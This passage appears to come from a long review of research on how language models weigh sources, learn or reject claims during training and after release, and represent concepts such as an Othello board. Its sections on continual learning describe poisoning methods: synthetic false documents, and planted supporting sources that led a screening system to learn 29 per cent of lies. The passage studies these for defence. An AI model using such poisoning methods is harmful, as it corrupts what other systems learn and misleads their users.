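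Khan and colleagues then used articles about 3,855 real events from AllSides, a website that collects coverage from the left, centre and right. Models had to choose one of three articles about each event. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the names they favoured. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they would still choose a right-leaning article if it appeared under one of those outlets' names.

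Some of these preferences are sensible. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for papers on health, but only 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. The preferences for news outlets also aren't fully explained by which words appear together in training text, the kind of association that led GPT-J to say that Google owned Bell Labs. Fox News often appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in public training collections, but the models ranked it low.

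Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its full name but only 53 per cent of the time under its handle on X, so it didn't reliably connect the two. A model that relies on how a name looks could also be fooled by an impostor. A strong preference between outlets isn't necessarily well founded, and Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

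A prompt can also contain claims from the person using the model. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of claims from a user with that of the same claims from a document. They tested 27 versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and test, the document had more influence than the user. This preference was stronger in models that had been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than in models that had only been pretrained, so the later stages of training seem to strengthen it.

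However, the difference was small: on average, a user's claim had about nine tenths as much influence as a document's. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced bare claims with ones that mentioned the details of the question. Models were also poor at telling right claims from wrong ones, and Li and colleagues call such models "impressionable". When a model was wrong and a source gave the right answer, the model switched 78 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the test and the type of source. When the model was right and the source was wrong, the model kept its answer only 31 to 41 per cent of the time.

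### Repeating a weak source

Repetition affected the models far more than a change of source usually did. Schuster and colleagues tested one table from a government office against two identical tables from the same social media user. The second copy added no information, but it shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 points and led every model to favor the social media user's table.

A second person's agreement can be real evidence, so the researchers tested it separately from repetition. When two different users each had their own copy of the table, the average shift was 34 points. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models kept their preference for the government. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. A careful reader would give much more weight to a second person's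 agreement than to repeated text, such as the wrong date for the bridge that ten websites copied.

Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in people. This is a particular problem for web search, where a false claim may appear on many pages. As with training data, removing duplicates would miss rewordings, and some of those may come from people who checked the facts for themselves.

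### Why the findings seem to conflict

Schuster and colleagues found a consistent preference for institutions, while the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested hardly responded to reliability. The tasks were different enough that both findings could be right.

A name such as "Civil Registry" indicates the kind of source. The 132 websites were all news outlets, many of them obscure, so a model needed information about each one to distinguish between them. Similarly, a person may sensibly trust a newspaper over a stranger without knowing which of two local newspapers makes fewer mistakes.

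With invented facts, a model also has little besides the source to judge a claim by. When the facts are real, it already has an answer and can reject a wild claim whatever its source. Schuster and colleagues also put two sources side by side, which makes the difference between them obvious. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed a model one source at a time and compared its updates across trials.

The choice of measure also matters, because a model can consistently prefer one source to another by only a small amount. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, switching the source between a government and a social media user changed the probability of an answer by only 3.4 points on average. An effect of that size can put governments above social media users in a ranking while having little influence on most answers.

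Khan and colleagues found strong preferences partly because they asked about journalistic standards, which directs a model's attention to the source. Most of the outlets they used were also well known. A model may respond strongly to the difference between the BBC and a tabloid but still fail to distinguish among two hundred lesser-known sites.

A test of this explanation could put two real news sites of known reliability in the same prompt and have them disagree about an unfamiliar fact. If the models favoured the more reliable site, presenting the sources one at a time would have hidden some of the models' ability to weigh sources. If they did so only for famous sites, the main problem would be their knowledge of the other sites.

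### Judging a source and using the judgement

A model could ignore reliability because it can't tell which sources are reliable, or because it can tell but doesn't use that information. Ashkinaze and colleagues found some of each. In one version of their experiment, they told models to rate the site's reliability before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' real scores, so the models could judge reliability to some extent, but not very well.

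The researchers then checked whether the models followed their own ratings. The correlation between the ratings and the size of the updates was 0.46, far higher than the correlation with the real reliability scores but well short of 1. Even 0.46 may overstate how closely the models followed their ratings. They had seen the claim before they rated the site, so they may have rated some sites lower because the claim looked wrong.

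The preference a model states between sources can also differ from the one its answers show. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favored the same one as when answering questions, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the preference was reversed. Asking a chatbot which sources are credible is therefore an unreliable way to find out which ones affect its answers.

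Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, looked for the same gap using made-up statistics. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimate. In some trials, one of the sources, an analyst, described a sensible method but reported a result the method couldn't have produced.

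In the customer example, the analyst gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent, based on a sample of 2,400. A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance in who ends up in the sample, and a sample of that size should give a range of roughly 73.3 to 76.7. When the researchers showed models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the specific flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. (The models also criticised every valid claim, so the researchers gave no credit for general doubts.)

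To see whether the models used this ability in the conversation, the researchers measured how much weight they gave the analyst:

weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A weight of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and a weight of 1 means that it followed the analyst. In one trial, the other sources put the figure at about 82 per cent, and the analyst put it at 49, with an impossibly narrow interval. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated 52 to 55. An estimate of 55 gives a weight of (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82.

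The researchers compared trials in which the analyst only described the method with trials in which the analyst also gave statistics. When only the analyst disagreed, impossible statistics raised the weight models gave the analyst about 74 per cent as much as valid statistics did. Models also named the analyst as the most credible source in 76 to 100 per cent of trials with impossible statistics, compared with 7 to 36 per cent when the analyst gave only a bare figure. Irrelevant technical jargon didn't have this effect, so the models didn't respond this way to everything that sounded scientific.

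These averages combine three subjects, and the evidence that models have an ability they don't use is much stronger for some subjects than for others. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of all the sources' influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement. An equal share would be 25 per cent. On customer retention, the analyst's share with Claude Opus 4.5 was 60 per cent both when the analyst described only the method and when the analyst gave the impossible interval, and 72 per cent with a valid interval. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. The impossible interval added almost nothing to the analyst's influence on these three models, which is how the researchers say a rational reader should respond.

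On marketing, the flaw was much harder to spot. No model identified it in more than 23 per cent of reviews, so models mostly missed it in the conversation because they were unable to spot it.

Public health provides the clearest example of a model not using an ability it had. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical cases, although measurement error should limit it to about 0.75. Opus 4.5 identified this flaw in 96 per cent of its reviews, but in the conversation the analyst's share of influence was higher with the impossible figure (84 per cent) than with a valid one (75 per cent).

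The models rarely mentioned such flaws while reasoning about the conversation. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29 per cent of the trials on customer retention, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. On the other two subjects, it questioned the statistics in about 2 per cent of trials.

Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, to separate valid from impossible statistics. The probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the model had read only the claim, but 0.52 and 0.56 when it had read the whole conversation. This suggests that the models hadn't checked the statistics before starting to reason, rather than that they had noticed the flaw and ignored it. However, the information may have been there in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

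### Changing the instructions

If models have abilities that they don't use, better instructions might help. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four longer prompts, and each improved something:

- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth.
- Asking a model to check whether its first answer was right made it better at keeping correct answers.
- Asking it to rate the site's reliability first raised source discernment, but only to 0.089.
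- Telling it to treat the task as Bayesian updating also raised source discernment, but models then changed their answers too much, gave up more of their correct ones and scored lower on truth discernment.

Telling a model to ignore something seems to work less well than telling it what to look for. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news outlet, which made little difference and sometimes increased the preference. In another of their tasks, models chose between sellers on Amazon. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised the share of trials in which it picked the cheapest offer from 48 to 70 per cent. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

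A simple instruction helped more when a model could already answer correctly without the source. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge, the share of correct answers it kept when shown a wrong source rose from 45 to 57 per cent, and it accepted correct information as readily as before. But the instruction would make little sense for a question about this morning's news, because the model needs the search results to answer it.

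Pradhan and Goley tried three prompts. A general request to think critically had almost no effect. An instruction to verify the statistics made most models trust the analyst less, but only Opus 4.5 became much better at separating impossible statistics from valid ones. The third prompt was a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. The table gives the weight each model placed on a lone dissenting analyst. The checklist figures are calculated from the changes Pradhan and Goley report.

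| Model | Impossible statistics, usual prompt | Valid statistics, usual prompt | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
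| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. GPT-5.4 trusted impossible statistics much less, and its trust in valid ones hardly changed. The Claude Opus and Sonnet models did lose some trust in valid statistics, but Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting produces "blanket skepticism" seems too pessimistic. The checklist's main weakness is that someone has to know in advance what is wrong. Ordinary users don't know this, and those who do have little need for the model's help in finding it.

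Fine-tuning can change these habits more thoroughly. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B so that when a table appeared twice, the model gave the same answers as the original model had given when the table appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78 to 79 per cent, and it worked for kinds of source that weren't in the training data. The model kept at least 72.5 per cent of its original preferences. The training taught the model to be consistent, but its original preferences weren't necessarily good.

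Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on questions accompanied by right, wrong and conflicting claims. The model's accuracy when a source was wrong rose from 11 to 52 per cent. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim only 65 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. Its scores on two standard tests of general ability barely changed.

### Newer models and web search

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. GPT-5.4 is the only one released in 2026, and it appears only in Pradhan and Goley's experiment. The newest models may well do better, particularly at noticing implausible claims, since that ability improved with size and release date. Source discernment didn't improve in the same way, so there is less reason to assume newer models have solved that problem.

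These experiments also gave the models their evidence and didn't let them look for more. A model told that a website "said" something therefore has only the user's word for it, and might reasonably discount the claim regardless of the site. To address this, Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, telling the models that they had searched the web and either verified the site's claim or found it in a search result. Across 8,000 trials, source discernment stayed close to zero.

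That answers the objection about hearsay, but the models still hadn't searched for anything. Researchers have started to build tests that are closer to real browsing. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) introduced a media literacy benchmark that tests whether models use the simple rules of thumb human researchers rely on to filter out untrustworthy information in their context. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) is about how agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) favour items from some sources over others.

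In a test comparable to the one the human fact-checkers took, a model would get a search engine and the American College of Pediatricians' article on bullying. Researchers would record whether the model found out who the College was before relying on the article.

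## Can a model be made to judge what it reads before learning it?

A model trained by gradient descent can judge a text before training on it, and researchers have built systems that do this. Most training leaves this step out, so the gap in judgement comes largely from current practice. The gap in learning over time comes partly from gradient descent itself, because training a finished model on new facts tends to damage what it already knew. Researchers have worked on these gaps by having models reason about their training text, rewarding results that a program can check, and letting systems change after release.

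### Working out what a text implies

Language models are often better at judging whether two statements are consistent than whether either is true. A model may be unable to recall how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but can work it out if the prompt gives his dates of birth and death, and can infer from those dates that he was not alive in the twenty-first century. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to decide what a model should train on.

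The method starts from a seed statement, such as "The bridge opened in 1905". The model writes statements that follow from the seed, such as "The bridge was not open in 1900", and statements that contradict it, such as "Trains crossed the bridge in 1898". It then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, considered on its own. It might give the seed 60 per cent, the implication 30 per cent and the contradiction 80 per cent.

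The next step is to find the most probable set of true and false labels that is consistent. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false. If the seed is false, the other two statements can each take their likelier label:

seed true: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

seed false: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224

The second figure is larger, so the method labels the seed false, although the model had rated it probably true. The model then learns from the statement about the trains and not from the seed. A careful reader similarly rejects a claim that sounds plausible but doesn't fit with everything else they know.

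Under this rule, though, related statements can count against a seed but never in its favour, because labelling the seed false lets every other statement take its likelier label. A true but surprising seed would therefore probably score badly.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, using CREAK, a set of true and false claims. The model wrote its own seeds, in ten batches of ten, without being told which were true. With their implications and contradictions, these gave 586 training examples, including rejected statements marked as false. After training, the model classified 83.5 per cent of CREAK claims correctly, up from 71.7 per cent, but it reached only 77.5 per cent without the consistency step. Training on just the seeds that the model rated as likely gave 80.0 per cent, and the margins of error are wide enough that the rest of the procedure may have added little. The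 model did contradict itself less. Given 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, it called both true in 19 per cent of pairs, down from 34 per cent.

A model can improve by training on its own text. The researchers prove that a simplified version of the method helps with a question if the model's seed answers are usually right and a right answer to one question helps it enough with another. If 80 per cent of the seed answers are right, for example, the second condition requires that seeing a right one make a correct answer to the other question at least 1.25 times as likely on average.

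In that experiment the model judged statements it had written itself. The researchers treated the seeds as true when they came from a trusted source or were new facts to be inserted, and discarded whatever conflicted with them. This makes a model learn a claim more fully. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten invented facts, Llama correctly answered 0.7 per cent of questions about their consequences. One version of deductive closure training raised that to 41.7 per cent, although with a thousand facts the best version reached only 15.4 per cent.

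So the same procedure can reject a claim or reinforce it, depending on whether a person has marked the source as trusted. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use it to train a model on consistent falsehoods, the kind that Krestnikov's models resisted least. If the truth check were applied to outside documents, which looks like a modest change, its results would depend on the model's own sense of what is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, that sense did not improve steadily during pretraining.

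### Thinking about a text without checking it

Later methods work on far more text, and most add explanation to it without checking whether it is true. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write out its thoughts about each training document, appended them to the document, and trained a new model on both. They prompted the first model for an expert's analysis of the complex parts but didn't ask it whether the document was right.

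Researchers trained two models with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one on documents with thoughts added by another model and one on documents without them. The thoughts took up so much room that the first model was trained on only about a third as many documents. It still solved 50.1 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 19.2 per cent for the second model, and 21.8 per cent of a harder set, compared with 9.1 per cent. Spelling out the steps behind an answer seems to make it much easier to learn, though some of the gain may come from imitating the model that wrote the thoughts, which had already been trained to reason.

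Even if the thoughts pointed out an error, the new model would still train on the document containing it. The model may still learn the error, since the model that Slocum and colleagues trained absorbed the claims in false documents even though it could recognise those documents as false when asked.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method based on how students study. The model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to something it has already learned. It then carries out each proposal in writing and is trained on the results.

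Researchers tested active reading on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. After training repeatedly on the relevant articles, the model answered 15.9 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on paraphrases of the articles raised this to 25.7 per cent, and training on questions and answers made from them raised it to 47.9 per cent. With active reading, the model reached 66.3 per cent, about the same as the original model scored with the articles in its prompt. Text written by a model nearly nine times larger worked slightly less well than text Llama 3.1 8B had written for itself, perhaps because people and models both learn best from material close to what they already understand.

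Active reading resembles good studying, but it is designed to help a model absorb a given body of text and has no step at which the model can decide that an article is wrong. Wikipedia is a fairly safe source, but the model would probably learn a false article just as well, because variety also made false documents effective in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta that adds a judge to pretraining. The model in training reads part of a document and writes 16 possible continuations of 128 tokens each. A stronger model, already trained, grades each continuation for accuracy, giving 1 if it finds no errors, 0.5 if it finds a possible error and 0 if it finds a definite one. It also compares their general quality. The method then moves the model in training towards the best continuation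 and away from the worst.

For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the average score on tests of factual accuracy rose from 42.3 to 57.6, while ordinary further training raised it only to 44.0. The judge model also marked most of those tests, which may have inflated the scores. But scores also improved on TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice questions needed no judge, rising from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version.

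This judge hardly tests the source. Its instructions describe the original human text as "assumed accurate" and tell it to look for errors in the model's continuation, using the original and its own general knowledge. In their safety experiments, by contrast, Tan and colleagues had another model rewrite unsafe passages, and the model in training could learn from the rewritten version. Engineers can therefore train a model to depart from a text. Doing the same for false claims would be harder, because a judge can recognize abuse from the passage alone but needs outside information to check a fact such as the date a bridge opened.

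Two other projects have models comment on pretraining documents. *Introspective X Training* (2026) comes closer to judging truth, since the model rates each document on its facts as well as its style, expertise, educational value and concision. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the comments compare the text with a charter of values, such as by noting whether it endorses violence or only reports it.

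### Correction by failure

When a model acts on a false claim, the result may show that the claim is false. Suppose a programming manual lists a function's two inputs in the wrong order, and a hundred websites copy the mistake. A model trained on these pages uses the wrong order in 90 per cent of its attempts. During reinforcement learning, a computer runs the model's code. Programs with the wrong order crash and earn a reward of 0, and the others earn 1, regardless of how many websites made the mistake.

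How fast the model changes depends on how often it already tries the right order. If that probability is p, the average reward rises with the softmax score for the right order at a rate of p × (1 − p). Here the rate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so at a learning rate of 1, one step raises that score by 0.09, lowers the wrong order's score by the same amount, and increases p from 10 to nearly 12 per cent. If the model tried the right order only once in a thousand attempts, the rate would be about 0.001, and one step would barely change p. A falsehood that the training text has fixed firmly enough may therefore survive, because the model almost never tries the right answer and so is rarely rewarded for it.

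Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make the general case for this kind of learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think systems that imitate people or aim to please human judges will not get far beyond what people already know. Without contact with the world, a system becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They suggest that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these ideas by running experiments.

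Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions, such as a student's exam results, the measured strength of a new material, or whether someone enjoyed a cake. Feedback on the cake would help the model that Slocum and colleagues taught, using false documents, to bake cakes at 450°F. People who ate the cake would dislike it, even if an expert who had read the same documents approved the recipe.

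Their paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. Its best numerical example is AlphaProof, a program that Google DeepMind built to prove theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof shows that a system can go well beyond the texts it started from, but not that it can recover from false ones, because a computer can check formal proofs and the human ones were presumably sound.

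For a more direct test, researchers could plant a false claim with synthetic documents and then reward the model on tasks where acting on the claim fails. They would also have to ask about the claim in other contexts, because a model might learn to write 350°F in recipes and still give the false 450°F in an essay on the chemistry of baking.

The larger difficulty is that many claims in books, such as the date of a bridge or a general's motives, have no such check. Other claims take years to check, and Silver and Sutton point out that nobody can finish a drug trial overnight. Rewards also measure whether a belief works, which is not quite the same as whether it is true, since Newton's mechanics is not exactly true but still works well enough for building bridges.

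Training on questions with known answers might still teach a model to weigh sources well on other questions. Engineers could show it conflicting sources on thousands of settled questions and reward it for finding the right answers. Some transfer is plausible, since the fine-tuning that made Gemma less sensitive to repetition also worked for kinds of source that weren't in its training data. But the model might learn a shortcut that works only for the settled questions, such as remembering the answers.

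### Changing the weights after release

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik complained that models learn essentially nothing after deployment. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system that learns a new passage by writing its own training text. The model lists what the passage implies, and fine-tuning on that list changes its weights. The researchers then ask the model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to the best answers.

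The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from a reading test. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before seeing a passage and only 33.5 per cent after fine-tuning on it directly. Fine-tuning on lists the model wrote itself raised the score to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 50 passages and five candidate lists per passage, the score reached 47.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

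SEAL rewards the model for recalling the passage. The questions and their correct answers came with the passage, so a false passage would earn the model as much reward as a true one. People also had to supply those questions in advance, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. Engineers still make most of the decisions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a system could in principle rewrite itself in any way a program can express, including by gathering its own data, but that SEAL and the paper's own experiments let the model produce only training text and settings.

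As SEAL learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a model with two weights shows why it happens. Suppose the model gets an old fact right when its weights add up to 2, and both weights start at 1. It gets a new fact right when the first weight is 3. Training on the new fact alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The weights now add up to 4, so the model gets the old fact wrong. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both facts, but the loss for the new fact doesn't depend on the second weight.

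Training on the old and new facts together would find those weights, and the same remedy works at full scale. When Lin and colleagues extended active reading to all of Wikipedia, they had to raise the learning rate, which damaged the model's earlier abilities. Mixing in a large amount of ordinary pretraining text restored those abilities and also improved recall of the new facts, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand. Forgetting can therefore be prevented, but this method takes a lot of extra training. Their final model trained on a trillion tokens each of new and ordinary text, four times over.

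*Nested Learning* (2025) seeks a remedy in the design of the network, which it treats as a system of connected optimisation problems. But updating a model without side effects was still hard in late 2026. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gave models successive batches of facts that had changed in the world, and also tested them on facts that had not. With one method of updating the weights, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) advises developers to check what else an update has altered and to keep people in charge of important updates.

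### Whether stored notes count as learning

A system can also change while its weights stay fixed, by keeping notes and adding the relevant ones to its prompt. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored lessons from corrections and from being told whether it had succeeded. With Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single try as a version that could only search a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

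As with the chatbot that remembers a user's name, the agent together with its notes has learned by both the engineers' and the psychologists' definitions, although the model inside it hasn't. *Nested Learning* points out that AI researchers often use "memorisation" and "learning" interchangeably, while neuropsychologists distinguish them. A useful test would be whether the notes help with tasks unlike the ones that produced them, because an agent whose notes only let it repeat an old solution has little more than a good memory.

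Notes help a system that needs to judge its sources, because a note can record who made a claim and when, and someone can delete it if the claim turns out to be false. Training tends to lose the source, and a false claim is much harder to remove from the weights than from a prompt. Models also still reason better about text in their prompts. On a test about company accounts, Llama 3.1 8B got 44 per cent of the questions right with the documents in its prompt and 27 per cent after active reading. Lin and colleagues reply that knowledge in the weights may eventually be more useful, because a model can connect facts that no search would have brought together.

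Notes don't fully prevent forgetting. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the best method for picking up changed facts wrote them straight into the model's instructions, but it too did worse on facts that hadn't changed. Its best score on the changed facts was only 0.24.

### Judging new claims as they arrive

A system that keeps learning after release needs judgement more than one with fixed weights, because anyone who can talk to it can try to teach it something false. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tests a system that screens a stream of claims, 30 per cent of them false, before training on them. One of its checks holds back claims that contradict what the model already knows. This stops many lies, but it can't distinguish a lie about a known fact from a true report that the fact has changed.

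The researchers therefore let the system learn a claim it had held back if a trusted source confirmed it. They tested this by mixing 100 real changes in with the lies. Versions that learned most of the changes kept 91 to 93 per cent of a separate set of old facts, compared with 97 per cent otherwise, so even well-chosen updates caused some forgetting.

The rule assumed that no trusted source would repeat a lie. When the researchers planted supporting sources for 30 per cent of the lies, the model learned 29 per cent of the lies about known facts as true, up from 8 per cent. Of every 1,000 claims it learned, 65 were false, compared with 41 when the system relied on a simulated judge instead of looking for sources. Looking for a second source made the system easier to fool because it couldn't reliably find out who was behind that source.

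## Do models represent the concepts behind the text?

Critics who say that language models have learned "only statistics" doubt that models grasp what a text is about. The best evidence comes from examining the models' internals. Researchers have found representations of a game board, of numbers and of countries, and have changed a model's answers by altering them. Nobody trained the models to form these representations. But a model can predict its data accurately without finding the law that produced the data, and it can learn that A is B and still fail to infer that B is A.

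### What would show that a model has a concept

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when a text named the bridge or called it "the colored bridge in SF", and when the model received a picture of it. It also worked across languages. The researchers checked whether it represented bridges or landmarks in general, and found that it reached its highest activity only for this bridge. They then forced its activity to ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally replies that it doesn't have one, but this time it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

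So the representation affects the output, although ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. A more convincing experiment would replace one concept with another and predict the new answer in advance. The case that a model represents something is strong when researchers have three kinds of evidence:

- They can read the thing from the model's internal activity.
- When they alter that activity, the output changes as it would if the thing itself had changed.
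- The model uses the same information in new tasks.

A successful probe shows only that information can be recovered from a model's activity. Suppose a probe can tell from that activity whether a sentence is about France. If the sentence contains the word "Paris", the probe itself may be making the connection between Paris and France, since even a network with random weights passes on a good deal of information about its input. Or the model may make the connection but never use it.

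Many properties also occur together, so that sentences about France, for example, tend to be about Europe too. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a probe can read several such properties, it can't show which one the model is using. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

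### A game board learned from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc that traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of moves from random legal games, with each move written as a single token, such as E3. The training text did not include the board, the rules, or the fact that E3 is next to E4.

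The network learned to continue a game with a legal move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It hadn't just memorised games. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers removed every game with one of those openings from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

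They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, the simplest kind, misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares, not much better than its error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A probe that was itself a small neural network misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. This more powerful probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves, but it still misclassified about 26 per cent on the untrained network, so training had added something that the probe could read.

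To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed it in the network's activity. For example, they picked a square with a white disc and adjusted the activity until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers tended to restore the original disc. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Measured against those moves, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, across 1,000 positions.

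They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to these positions, so the network must have been applying what it had learned about legal moves rather than recalling what usually came next.

The linear probe failed because the earlier researchers had trained it to look for the wrong categories. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) studied the same network and found that it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves, since the rules are the same for both when put this way. A linear probe can't turn "mine" into "black", because the translation reverses every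 turn. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on "mine" and "theirs" instead, it recovered the board almost perfectly.

Other language models also learn to represent the Othello board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal activity to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small network.

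*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a preliminary investigation on the forum LessWrong, found signs that the network uses many separate rules to keep track of the board, each covering a small part of it. For example, it seems to have one rule for a particular square after a particular kind of move, and another for the square beside it. It doesn't seem to have learned the single rule for flipping discs that a person applies everywhere.

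Vafa and colleagues found another limit when they adapted Othello models to new tasks. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. A model that represents the board well should easily treat them differently when a new task requires it, but these models tended to treat them alike. Information about which moves were legal carried over best, and that is what their original training had rewarded. The edits show that an Othello network can use a record of the board to choose legal moves, but not that it can use the record for every other task.

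### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have worked out in detail how one small network went from storing the sums it had seen to using a procedure that works for all sums.

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the numbers on a clock start again after twelve. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and other colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a version in which the numbers start again at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

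The network soon got the training sums right but the others wrong, which means it had memorised answers. After much more training on the same sums, it got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

Nanda and his colleagues examined the weights and found that the network had turned each number into an angle, as a clock does, and worked with the angle's cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it combined them using formulas from school trigonometry:

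cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. Five o'clock is 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

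The network then scores every possible answer c by how closely its angle matches:

score for c = cos(a + b − c)

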